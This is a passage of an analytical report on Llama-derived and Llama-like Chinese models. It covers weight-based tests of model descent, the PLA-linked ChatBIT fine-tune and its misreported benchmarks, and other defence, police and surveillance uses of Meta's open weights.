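In Baichuan's table, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B, which was adapted from Llama's weights, scored 38.8 percent on the Chinese benchmark C-Eval. Baichuan's first 13-billion-parameter model and Baichuan 2 13B, both newly pretrained, scored 52.4 and 58.1 percent. The developers had all started from much the same design, but those who could afford to pretrain on Chinese text from the beginning got much better Chinese models.

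Developers in China and elsewhere have continued to release models that resemble Llama. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, compares the code for several of them in the Transformers library. Apart from an optional switch, the code for Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones. Mistral AI's code differs by limiting which earlier tokens each token can attend to, and the code for Google's Gemma differs in a few details, such as the choice of gate in the feed-forward block. According to the study, the released models also differ in data, training and scale, which this code doesn't show.

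### What Meta's papers taught

Most of the parts were known before Llama, but Meta had shown how well they worked together. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers reported that LLaMA-13B outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, and that they had trained it only on publicly available text. This suggested that a company might not need private data to build a competitive model. The paper described its data sources in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the mix, and the developers of RedPajama, an open dataset, did so within two months.

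The result for small models extended DeepMind's 2022 finding that many large models were undertrained, and that the best balance for a fixed amount of computing was about 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on about 77. This is inefficient if the aim is the best model for a given training budget, but a smaller model needs less computing each time somebody uses it. Meta reported that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

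01.AI applied the same reasoning. It chose 34 billion parameters so that the model, stored at 4 bits per weight, would fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and it made up for the smaller size by training on more text, about 91 tokens per parameter. Baichuan trained its 7-billion-parameter model on about 370 tokens per parameter and found that it, too, was still improving. Any of these companies could have tried longer training after reading DeepMind's paper, but Meta's results made it less risky, and the public weights let them check those results themselves.

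Meta also published its training settings, and one of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low wastes computing time. Meta used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for its two smaller LLaMA models and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the two larger ones. 01.AI used the same values for Yi-6B and Yi-34B. Alibaba used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B and, like Meta, batches of 4 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave a much lower rate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a model of about 7 billion parameters. The simplest explanation is that both companies started with Meta's values, though these are round numbers that a team could find by itself.

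Baichuan's work gives an idea of how much computing a developer needs to test training settings for itself. Yang and colleagues trained small models, from 10 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to a trillion tokens each, and used the results to predict how well the full-sized ones would do. By the compute rule, the largest trial run alone would take about 9 percent as much computing as training Baichuan 2 13B. Baichuan ran these trials even though it had Meta's papers. Published settings can narrow the search, but a developer with new data and a new vocabulary still has to test them.

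### Testing whether weights descend from other weights

When a model's weights are public, others can check its developer's account of how it was trained. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

The method relies on the fact that the units inside a feed-forward block can be in any order. A unit is one row of G, the matching row of U and the matching column of D, and moving all three together to a new position does not change the model's output. Two models trained from different random starting weights have no reason to end up with similar units in the same positions. But if one developer continues training another's model, each unit usually remains more like the old unit in its position than like any other old unit.

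To use this, Zhu and colleagues take the table U from the same layer of both models and measure the similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. A standard algorithm then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If d is the difference between a row's position in one model and its partner's position in the other, and h is the number of rows, the test computes a rank correlation:

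r = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (h(h² − 1))

The value of r is 1 if every row pairs with the row in the same position, and close to 0 for unrelated models, whose rows pair in random order. A 7-billion-parameter Llama has 11,008 units per layer, so chance alone rarely moves r more than about 0.02 from zero. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models are independent, and combines the p-values from all 32 layers.

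The team tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B, which make 210 pairs. The test detected all 69 pairs with a common origin, including pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Meta had used. The other 141 pairs were independent. The tester sets the false-positive rate by choosing a cut-off, so at 0.001 about one independent pair in a thousand will be wrongly identified as related. A far lower cut-off would still catch the related pairs because their p-values are so small. For Llama 2 7B and its known derivatives, they were too small for the computer to represent. Between Llama 2 7B and the first LLaMA-7B, the p-value was 0.60, which is consistent with Meta having trained Llama 2 from new random weights.

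As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained two models that shared no weights but had the same design and training text. Only the random starting weights and the order of the text differed. They ran four kinds of test on the pair at four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and at 0.027 it was far above the values for related models.

Comparing what models write is much less reliable. In the same study, Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a similar problem with a measure based on how models relate tokens to one another. Models trained on identical data without shared weights scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.38 for models of different sizes from the same family.

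Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the simple test by shuffling the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. They feed text through both models and pair the models' units twice, once by the output of G and once by the output of U. G and U have to be shuffled together, so the two pairings agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in. The p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 independent model pairs they were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, and the test again detected every related pair. It also works when the tables have different sizes. The team used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

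This second test would suit Yi-34B, because its tables differ in size from those of every Llama that 01.AI could have downloaded. Both companies' weights are public, so anyone with enough computer memory can run the test. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a newer method to a relative of Yi-34B, Yi-1.5-9B, and reports a similarity of 0.0003 with Llama 3.1 8B. Related pairs score at least 0.97 and unrelated ones at most 0.23. This result does little to settle the dispute, because Meta released Llama 3.1 two months after 01.AI released Yi-1.5, so Yi-1.5 couldn't have descended from it. A comparison with the first LLaMA or Llama 2 would be useful.

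Even a clear negative result would not rule out that a developer had used Llama 2 to write some of its training text, which would have broken Meta's licence. These tests aren't designed to detect that. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if its developer started from random weights, even if the developer then trained it on another model's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven tests of descent, also treats distilled models as unrelated.

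## ChatBIT: a military question-answering model built on LLaMA-13B

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team built ChatBIT, a chatbot for Chinese military intelligence work, by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B to answer questions about military subjects. Two of the researchers work for research institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The paper came out in June 2024, but few people outside China seem to have noticed it until 1 November, when Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, wrote about it.

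### The team and its purpose

Three of the six authors, Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang, are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Wei Shunping is at Minzu University in Beijing. The other two belong to the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. Geng Guotong works at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The seven-page paper appeared in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

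Zhang had worked on Chinese text for many years before Llama existed. According to his Beijing Institute of Technology profile, he heads a language-processing laboratory and created a well-known program for splitting Chinese text into words. In 2022 a project he led won a second prize in China's national awards for defence science and technology. In 2023 he and Li Chunjin published an assessment of ChatGPT's Chinese. Because the team already had this experience, it needed a large trained model more than it needed guidance on using one.

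The paper is about open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news reports, social media and technical papers. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Zhang and colleagues argue that armed forces increasingly use this material, but that existing language models hallucinate (make up plausible but false statements) too often for analysts to rely on them. To address this, they built a specialised model by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects, which they had collected from the internet.

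Other researchers at Geng's institute had described the same need a few months earlier, in a November 2023 article summarised in *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. They complained that people who gather intelligence on foreign defence technology had no language models designed for their work and too little text to train one, partly because it is difficult to train on state secrets. Collecting the records online avoids that difficulty, and it also means that the fine-tuning taught ChatBIT nothing secret.

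### The comparison with Vicuna

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on questions of military knowledge. Vicuna is a chatbot that students and academics from five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, released in March 2023. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT. This was the simpler kind of distillation, with ChatGPT as the teacher. The team adapted the training scripts from Stanford's Alpaca and raised the maximum length of an example from 512 tokens to 2,048. Training took a day on eight A100s. It cost about $300 on spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at short notice, and would have cost around $1,000 at ordinary prices.

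The original Vicuna had the same base model as ChatBIT but was fine-tuned on different examples. The ChatBIT abstract refers to "Vicuna-13B" without a version number, so the model may be a later version built on Llama 2. The Vicuna team switched to Llama 2 in August 2023, according to the release notes for its software on PyPI, a catalogue of Python programs.

ChatBIT scored higher on all four of the measures that Zhang and colleagues used:

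| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | share of the answer's word sequences that are also in the reference | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | single words of the reference that the answer contains | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | pairs of neighbouring words of the reference that the answer contains | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | longest series of words in the same order in both | 1.59 |

All four metrics compare a model's answer with a reference answer the testers consider good. IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and ROUGE followed two years later for summaries. Both run from 0 to 1, but researchers often multiply them by 100, as Zhang and colleagues must have done.

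BLEU looks at sequences of one, two, three and four words. If p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short answers. It is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. Without it, a model could score well by giving only a few words that were likely to match. Unlike BLEU, ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference the answer covers, though many programs average this with how much of the answer appears in the reference.

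BLEU and ROUGE can score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a question asks where the US Army Research Laboratory has its headquarters, and the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Adelphi, Maryland." One model answers "The laboratory is in Adelphi, Texas." This matches the reference on five of six words, four of five word pairs, three of four three-word sequences and two of three four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 1/3, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 76 out of 100. Another model answers "Its headquarters are at Adelphi in Maryland." This shares three words with the reference but no pair of neighbouring words, so its BLEU score is 0. The wrong answer also scores higher on ROUGE-1 (83 to 50), ROUGE-2 (80 to 0) and ROUGE-L (83 to 33).

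Over thousands of longer answers, such accidents partly cancel out, and a model that knows more will usually score somewhat higher. But the measures don't distinguish a false statement from a true one that uses the same words, and Zhang and colleagues set out to solve the problem of false statements. A model can also gain a few points just by matching the usual length, phrasing and vocabulary of the reference answers. ChatBIT was trained on 100,000 military dialogues, whereas Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT about any subject they chose. If the test questions came from the same collection as ChatBIT's training data, as is common, ChatBIT also had the advantage of training on answers in the same style.

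The size of the lead is also hard to interpret because the abstract gives only the differences, and 2.39 points would mean more if Vicuna had scored 5 than if it had scored 40. A more useful test would have had military analysts check the answers for errors without knowing which model wrote them, or measured whether analysts worked faster and made fewer mistakes with ChatBIT than with a search engine. The published gains make it likely that the fine-tuning had some effect, but they don't show whether ChatBIT would help an intelligence officer.

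### How "90 percent" became attached to ChatBIT

Pomfret and Pang wrote in the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that ChatBIT had outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4. Cheung (2024) makes clear in the Jamestown Foundation article *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that the 90% figure refers to Vicuna. Tom's Hardware then applied it to ChatBIT itself in a headline.

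The number comes from the Vicuna Team's announcement. The team had GPT-4 generate questions in eight categories, selected ten from each, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to these 80 questions, scoring each answer out of 10. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which was 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 was only the judge, and the comparison was with ChatGPT, which at the time normally ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about mathematics and code.

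Percentages on this scale also make models seem better than they are. In the same evaluation, the untuned LLaMA-13B, which Meta had not trained to answer questions, got 513 points, or 74 percent of Vicuna's 694. The result also can't be extended to ChatBIT from its comparison with Vicuna, because the two comparisons used different questions and measures. A model can produce answers closer to a set of military references than Vicuna's and still do worse on nearly all of the Vicuna Team's 80 questions.

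### LLaMA-13B or Llama 2 13B?

Meta released LLaMA-13B in February 2023 and Llama 2 13B in July. The ChatBIT abstract gives the base model as "LLaMA-13B" in both Chinese and English. The copy of the Reuters article published by the South African newspaper Daily Maverick gives it as "Llama 2 13B" but dates that model's release to February 2023, which is when LLaMA-13B came out.

Reuters appears to have noticed the problem within hours. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing Reuters on the afternoon of 1 November, called the model Llama 13B. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reproduces a version of the report with "an earlier Llama 13B" and no release date. The next day, The Japan Times (2024) printed intermediate wording, an "earlier Llama 2 13B" model, in a sentence with missing words, perhaps left over from the editing.

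Cheung's article contains much the same contradiction. He describes the base as a 13-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 2, but he also says it was trained on one trillion tokens and cites the paper that introduced the first LLaMA. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. Haver, who cites the Chinese paper directly, calls the base Llama 13B. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025) still named Llama 2 thirteen months after the Chinese paper came out.

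The base was therefore very probably the first LLaMA. This isn't certain, because researchers sometimes write "LLaMA" for any model in the family, and an abstract is only the team's own description. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' independence test could identify the base if someone had ChatBIT's weights. The test found no relation between LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B, so if the 13-billion-parameter models are also unrelated, a derivative should match only one of them.

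The AMS researchers had no right to use either the first LLaMA or Llama 2 for this project, but the terms they broke depend on which one they used. The ban that Reuters quoted, on use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", comes from the Acceptable Use Policy that Meta introduced with Llama 2. If the researchers used LLaMA-13B, they instead broke its older licence, which permitted only non-commercial research and also excluded military purposes.

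How the ChatBIT team got the weights affects what the case can show about open releases. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers it had approved. A professor at a Beijing university could have applied in his own name, but after the weights leaked, it was easier to download a copy. Nobody has shown how the team got its file, though a leaked copy seems the likelier source. If the team did use one, ChatBIT is poor evidence about Meta's later decision to let anyone download Llama 2, but better evidence that sharing weights only with selected researchers didn't keep them from the PLA for long.

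Llama 2 13B would probably have served the team at least as well. Meta had trained it on twice as much text as LLaMA-13B, and it had been available for almost a year when the ChatBIT paper appeared. So a more secure release of the first LLaMA would have delayed this project by a few months at most, unless Meta had also withheld Llama 2.

### What the weights saved

The rule of thumb for training compute shows how small the team's own share of the computing was. It puts Meta's training run for LLaMA-13B at 7.8 × 10²² operations. For ChatBIT, assume that each of the 100,000 records was 500 tokens long and that the team went through the set three times. That makes 150 million tokens:

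6 × 13 billion × 150 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Meta's training run was about 6,700 times as large as the fine-tuning. It took 135,000 A100-hours, so the fine-tuning would have taken about 20 A100-hours, or $40 at $2 an hour.

The 500 tokens are a guess. With records of 200 tokens the ratio would be about 17,000 to 1, and with records of 2,000 tokens about 1,700 to 1. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in his account of LoRA, so the team probably used that method, which would lower the 6 in the ChatBIT calculation to about 4 and raise the ratio to 10,000 to 1. Small jobs also use the hardware less efficiently, which would lower the ratio. Vicuna's training took a day on eight A100s, or 192 GPU-hours, for fewer records, though many of them were long conversations. ChatBIT's final training run realistically cost tens to hundreds of dollars, and the salaries for collecting and cleaning the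 records almost certainly cost more.

The ratio of 6,700 compares the work that went into the downloaded file with the work the team added. It doesn't measure how much Meta saved the PLA, which depends on what the team would have done without the file. A military academy could afford the roughly $270,000 that Meta's run would have cost, though it would hardly spend that on one journal paper, and it would also have needed a trillion tokens of text and people who could run the training. The more plausible alternative was to fine-tune another downloadable model, and by the middle of 2023 there were several, including Chinese ones. The team needed Meta's weights to build ChatBIT as it did, but it could probably have built a similar chatbot without them.

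### Cheung's reading and Meta's reply

Cheung told Reuters that the paper was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. In his article he writes that ChatBIT "appears to be a powerful model", based on the scores and sample answers in the paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave a more detailed explanation than Vicuna of how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness. According to Cheung, the AMS researchers consider such results a sign that the model is ready for use in military question answering, situational analysis and operational support.

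Cheung has solid evidence that PLA researchers wanted to use Llama and did use it. Their paper documents this, and he found other Chinese defence and police studies built on Llama. His evidence that ChatBIT is powerful is much weaker. He calls BLEU and ROUGE military-relevant benchmarks, but they are general measures of overlap between texts. Researchers choose which sample answers to publish and have little reason to include bad ones. The laboratory describes its work on a public website, so an analyst could find the information in a correct summary of it within a minute. Cheung's conclusion that the Chinese adaptations of Llama are improving the country's defence capabilities goes further than these results support.

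Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and the company said it took measures to prevent misuse. Pomfret and Pang pointed out that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms once a model is public, and Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers". They are right, because Meta can't disable a downloaded file and would have to sue a Chinese military academy over research that the academy's own government supports. A few days later Meta announced that US national-security agencies could use Llama, but this made no difference to the PLA.

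Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most such models, and said this made her wonder what new capability the researchers had gained. Her comparison leaves out what ChatBIT keeps from LLaMA-13B's training on a trillion tokens, which is the reason for starting from someone else's weights. And 100,000 examples is not small for a fine-tuning set, since the developers of Alpaca, Vicuna and Yi's chat version each used fewer.

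Pineau's argument is stronger on how much ChatBIT could have learned about military affairs, or even about Chinese. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team trained LLaMA-13B on billions of extra tokens, and its version still got only about 40 percent on C-Eval's Chinese exam questions. If the estimate of 150 million tokens is roughly right, ChatBIT's training data could teach the model military terms and a manner of answering, but probably not broad knowledge of the field. The ChatBIT team could have avoided part of the problem by starting from a version that others had already adapted to Chinese, but the abstract mentions only LLaMA-13B.

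Pineau worked for the company under criticism, and Cheung writes professionally about the dangers of Chinese military technology, so neither was neutral. Reuters asked William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology the broader question of whether the United States could keep China away from such technology. He didn't see how it could, given how much the two countries' best scientists collaborate. His argument supports the substitution claim in a general way, though collaboration between scientists spreads methods more readily than it spreads trained weights.

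A Pentagon spokesman said that open models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep watching what competitors could do. China's defence ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not answer Reuters' questions. Acen found some cautious reactions in Asia but no significant policy change there by July 2025.

### Deployment and later work

No public evidence shows that the PLA has put ChatBIT into service. Pomfret and Pang noted that the paper doesn't specify whether anyone was using the model, and Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities. The more alarming uses in the news reports, such as strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making, come from a passage about what the researchers hoped to explore in future. Haver warns that organisations developing such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

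Some PLA researchers were also cautious. Haver describes a February 2024 article in which members of Geng's institute saw large possible gains from adding systems like ChatGPT to military command, but warned that the limits of these systems as sources of intelligence could have catastrophic consequences. An openly published paper with modest scores looks more like a feasibility study than a description of a system already in use, although a military that used ChatBIT would have little reason to announce it.

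No follow-up paper under the name ChatBIT seems to have appeared either. The closest match is a patent application that Geng's institute filed in December 2024, which lists an inventor named Geng Guotong first. It describes a method for fine-tuning a general language model to write accurate Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, again for open-source intelligence. Haver reports that the application repeats the complaint that general models lack the understanding and judgement needed for this work.

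The application refers to Llama, but also to BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, and to three Chinese model families, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. Six months after the ChatBIT paper, the institute was treating Llama as one possible base among several.

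## Chinese defence and police studies that used Llama

ChatBIT drew most of the attention, but Cheung's article also described several other Llama projects, by two state-owned arms companies and by police researchers. He headed this part "Llama-Based Models Deployed for Predictive Policing and Electronic Warfare". "Deployed" is too strong, because the work described is a simulation, a conference paper and some police techniques still under study.

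### Air-combat jamming at AVIC

Cheung gives a measured result for only one of these projects, a study from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which the US government lists as a company with ties to the PLA. Peng Haojie and three colleagues published it in October 2024 in the *Journal of Detection & Control*. It deals with self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft interferes with a radar trying to track it. For example, the aircraft can mask its own echo with noise or send back imitation echoes that show up as false targets on the enemy's display. The aircraft has to keep adjusting its jamming because the enemy moves and reacts.

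The team split the job between two programs. Llama 2 set the strategy by choosing parameters for disrupting the radar, and a reinforcement-learning agent made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Such an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the situation s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number that its designers have defined to be high when things go well. Training pushes the agent towards actions that raise the total over a whole engagement,

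r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is usually slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. In a two-level arrangement, the agent chooses its action from s together with θ, the settings that the language model has picked.

Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* describes a project by AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. It is almost certainly the same study, since it has the same subject and appeared in the same journal in the same month, according to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*. Software converts the incoming data into numbers and then into a written description for the language model. Other software translates the model's reply into commands for the jammer. The next readings reflect what the jammer has just done, forming a feedback loop.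 The division of labour makes sense because a language model that writes its answer one token at a time may need a second or more, and a jammer often has to react much faster.

The team also trained Llama 2 itself. Cheung cites the study for direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The Decoder reports that the training material included technical literature on radar as well as classified combat logs, weapons inventories and manuals, most of it in Chinese. If that is right, the team needed a model on its own computers, since a Chinese defence institute would hardly send such documents to a foreign company's server. But any other downloadable model would have met this need.

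### What a higher reward means

In one simulation run, the two programs together raised the reward by about 25 to 31 percent. Cheung takes this to mean more successful jamming and fewer ineffective actions. How much safer the increase would make an aircraft depends on how the designers defined the reward.

Suppose the designers give an agent 1 point for each second the enemy radar loses track of the aircraft and deduct 0.2 points for each second the jammer is on. In a 100-second fight, an agent that jams throughout and breaks the track for 50 seconds earns 50 − 20 = 30 points. Another agent that breaks the track for 50 seconds with only 60 seconds of jamming earns 50 − 12 = 38 points. Its reward is 27 percent higher, but the enemy could track the aircraft for just as long. If the designers had also given 70 points for completing the flight, the scores would be 100 and 108, and the second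 agent's reward would be 8 percent higher.

A simulated radar also does only what the researchers programmed it to do, while a real one may switch frequencies or use a mode that its owner has kept secret. An agent trained against a poor simulation may have learned tricks that work only in that simulation. Some researchers limit their claims to the simulator. In *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that jam each other and had a language model plan the opponent's flight paths. This opponent often earned higher rewards than one that flew fixed paths, and the researchers presented the method as a way to make tests inside the simulator harder.

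According to Chen, test results suggest that the AVIC system makes better decisions than conventional reinforcement learning or experienced human experts. The Decoder describes the project as still in testing. It is unclear whether Llama 2 would need to run on the aircraft. The title of Peng's paper refers to optimising the training of jamming strategies, and Pomfret and Pang quote a similar phrase. The language model could therefore have helped to train the agent on the ground, with only the agent installed on the aircraft. However, Chen writes of a model that can command a drone.

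Cheung mentions no trial of another language model in place of Llama 2, so the gain is weak evidence for the value of Meta's weights in particular. The Chengdu institute has also used other models. Two of its researchers worked with two from Zhejiang University on a simulation in which a language model assigns tasks within a swarm. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues described the situation in text, gave the description to general-purpose models, including GPT and DeepSeek, and turned the answers into commands. They relied on carefully written prompts, which make it fairly easy to replace one model with another.

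### Simulated troops at NORINCO

In August 2024, three researchers at a science institute under China North Industries Group (NORINCO), a state-owned arms maker under US sanctions, presented a conference paper on computer-generated forces. These are the soldiers, vehicles and aircraft that software controls in a military simulation, so that trainees can fight an enemy without hundreds of people playing it. Programmers traditionally write rules for these forces, such as retreating when losses pass a certain level, but the rules take a long time to write and trainees can learn to predict them.

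The NORINCO researchers thought models such as Llama 2 could turn information about the terrain, the mission and the enemy into a plan, and write varied scripts for how individual units carry it out. One of their figures shows a training loop for Llama 2 70B. Cheung connects the paper with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more answers like the ones they rated highly.

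This model is much larger than the one behind ChatBIT. If ordinary fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 200 gigabytes of memory, a 70-billion-parameter model needs more than a terabyte, which NORINCO could presumably afford. The size is less of a problem for a training simulator than for an aircraft, because a simulator can run on servers in a building. The model's mistakes would also do less harm in an exercise than in combat, which makes training simulators one of the easier military uses to introduce.

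Cheung reports no test results from the paper. He writes that the method can create realistic simulations and could improve the PLA's training. Testing whether it improves training would require training one group of officers against the new simulated enemy and another against the old one, then comparing their performance.

### Police reports in Yueqing

The two police papers propose more ordinary work for Llama. Xu Weijun and two colleagues published theirs in *China Security and Protection* in June 2024. Two months later, Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang wrote in a police-college journal about the police in Yueqing, Zhejiang province. In Cheung's summary, Llama would pick out the important details in reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. It could also draw on social-media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to help police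 decide where to respond first.

Cheung gives no figures for how often the model misclassified a report or omitted something important, or for how much time officers saved after checking its work. He presents the benefits as theoretical and says researchers were still studying how to apply the techniques in Yueqing and elsewhere. Predicting crime would need a stricter test than summarising reports, because crime records partly reflect where the police have already looked.

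His footnotes also mix police and military work. He writes that Chinese researchers have built training sets from classified documents and used feedback from military personnel, citing Xu's paper on policing. The claim may be true, and The Decoder reports something similar about the AVIC study, but a paper about police work is weak support for it.

The police didn't need Llama for any of this, because by the time these papers came out, several Chinese companies had released models that were much better in Chinese than Llama 2. There was also a political objection to foreign models. In a June 2024 article described by Haver, researchers at the People's Public Security University of China warned that careless use of ChatGPT could weaken the Communist Party's ideological leadership of intelligence work. They pointed out that an American company had trained ChatGPT largely on English text, which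 is equally true of Llama.

### A surveillance tool that named Llama 3.1

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described a tool that may have been closer to real use. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Chinese and kept Chinese business hours, and it judged that they likely came from China. They had used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which was supposed to search posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for discussions of Chinese politics, above all calls to join protests about human rights in China. In texts they had ChatGPT proofread, the operators also claimed that their findings had reached Chinese embassies, and intelligence agents who were watching protests in Britain, Germany, the United States and elsewhere.

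The operator of a separate account in the group used ChatGPT to debug and modify code for the tool. The code most often named llama3.1:8b as the model that would analyse the posts and generate text. This is the label for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own computer. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

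OpenAI said the tool "appeared to be powered by a non-OpenAI model" and that it had seen no evidence of the tool running on OpenAI's models. It couldn't verify the sales pitches, and it didn't know whether, how or where anybody had deployed the code. OpenAI had seen the code, which is good evidence that somebody was writing a surveillance program for Llama 3.1. The claims that the program worked and that Chinese security services received output from it come from people who were apparently trying to sell it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said it was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind that the company had uncovered, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*.

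OpenAI competes with Meta and had some interest in pointing to Llama, but its report is also unflattering to ChatGPT, which had helped with both the code and the sales pitches. OpenAI found the operation only because the operators had used ChatGPT. If they had worked only with downloaded models, neither company could have noticed.

OpenAI's description does not suggest that the operators had trained Llama further. Using Llama seems to have saved them the work of making a model, but other models could have done the same. Ollama also runs Alibaba's Qwen models, and a programmer can switch by changing the model's name in the code and perhaps rewording the instructions. The same account had worked on other code, apparently for analysing malware, that referred to Qwen and to a DeepSeek model. OpenAI observes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people who misuse AI may use different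 models at different points in their work, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

### Patent applications

Haver searched more widely, through Chinese military articles, patent applications, procurement records and companies' publicity. She concluded in June 2025 that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools with a mix of foreign and Chinese models, including Meta's. She follows a US intelligence standard in which "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent. Her judgement is based on the evidence as a whole, and some of the records are stronger evidence than others.

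A published experiment such as AVIC's is good evidence that a team ran the model, though the team may have stopped there. A patent application is weaker, because it describes a method that the applicant wants to own, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a finished system works well. The applications that Haver found name many models:

| Applicant | Filed | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
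| AMS War Research Institute | June 2024 | turning online news into event data | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| AMS Systems Engineering Institute | September 2024 | intelligence summaries | Llama, Llama 2, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, ChatGLM, ERNIE, Qwen-VL and others |
| National University of Defense Technology | October 2024 | processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
| NORINCO's Ordnance Science and Research Academy | October 2024 | support for all stages of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
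| AMS Military Science Information Research Center | December 2024 | Chinese briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

An applicant may name a model in an application without having used it. The Systems Engineering Institute's list also includes Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which the institute can't have run because Google DeepMind never released them.

The university's satellite application mentions Llama repeatedly and depends on it most clearly. In its example, a user asks for information about a target area, and an agent works out that the task involves survey data and images, prepares the data and analyses the area. Llama 2 7B handles only text, so it would plan these steps while other software examined the images.

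NORINCO's academy described its method in more detail than most patent applicants. The method fine-tunes a military model on material from five kinds of source, including spies, intercepted signals and satellite imagery. The model is derived from ChatGLM, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI developed. The academy received the patent in May 2025. One part of NORINCO had studied Llama 2 for simulated troops, and two months after the conference paper another part chose a Chinese model for intelligence. If the corporation had depended on Meta, it would probably have used Llama in the more ambitious project as well.

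### Tenders and a military supplier

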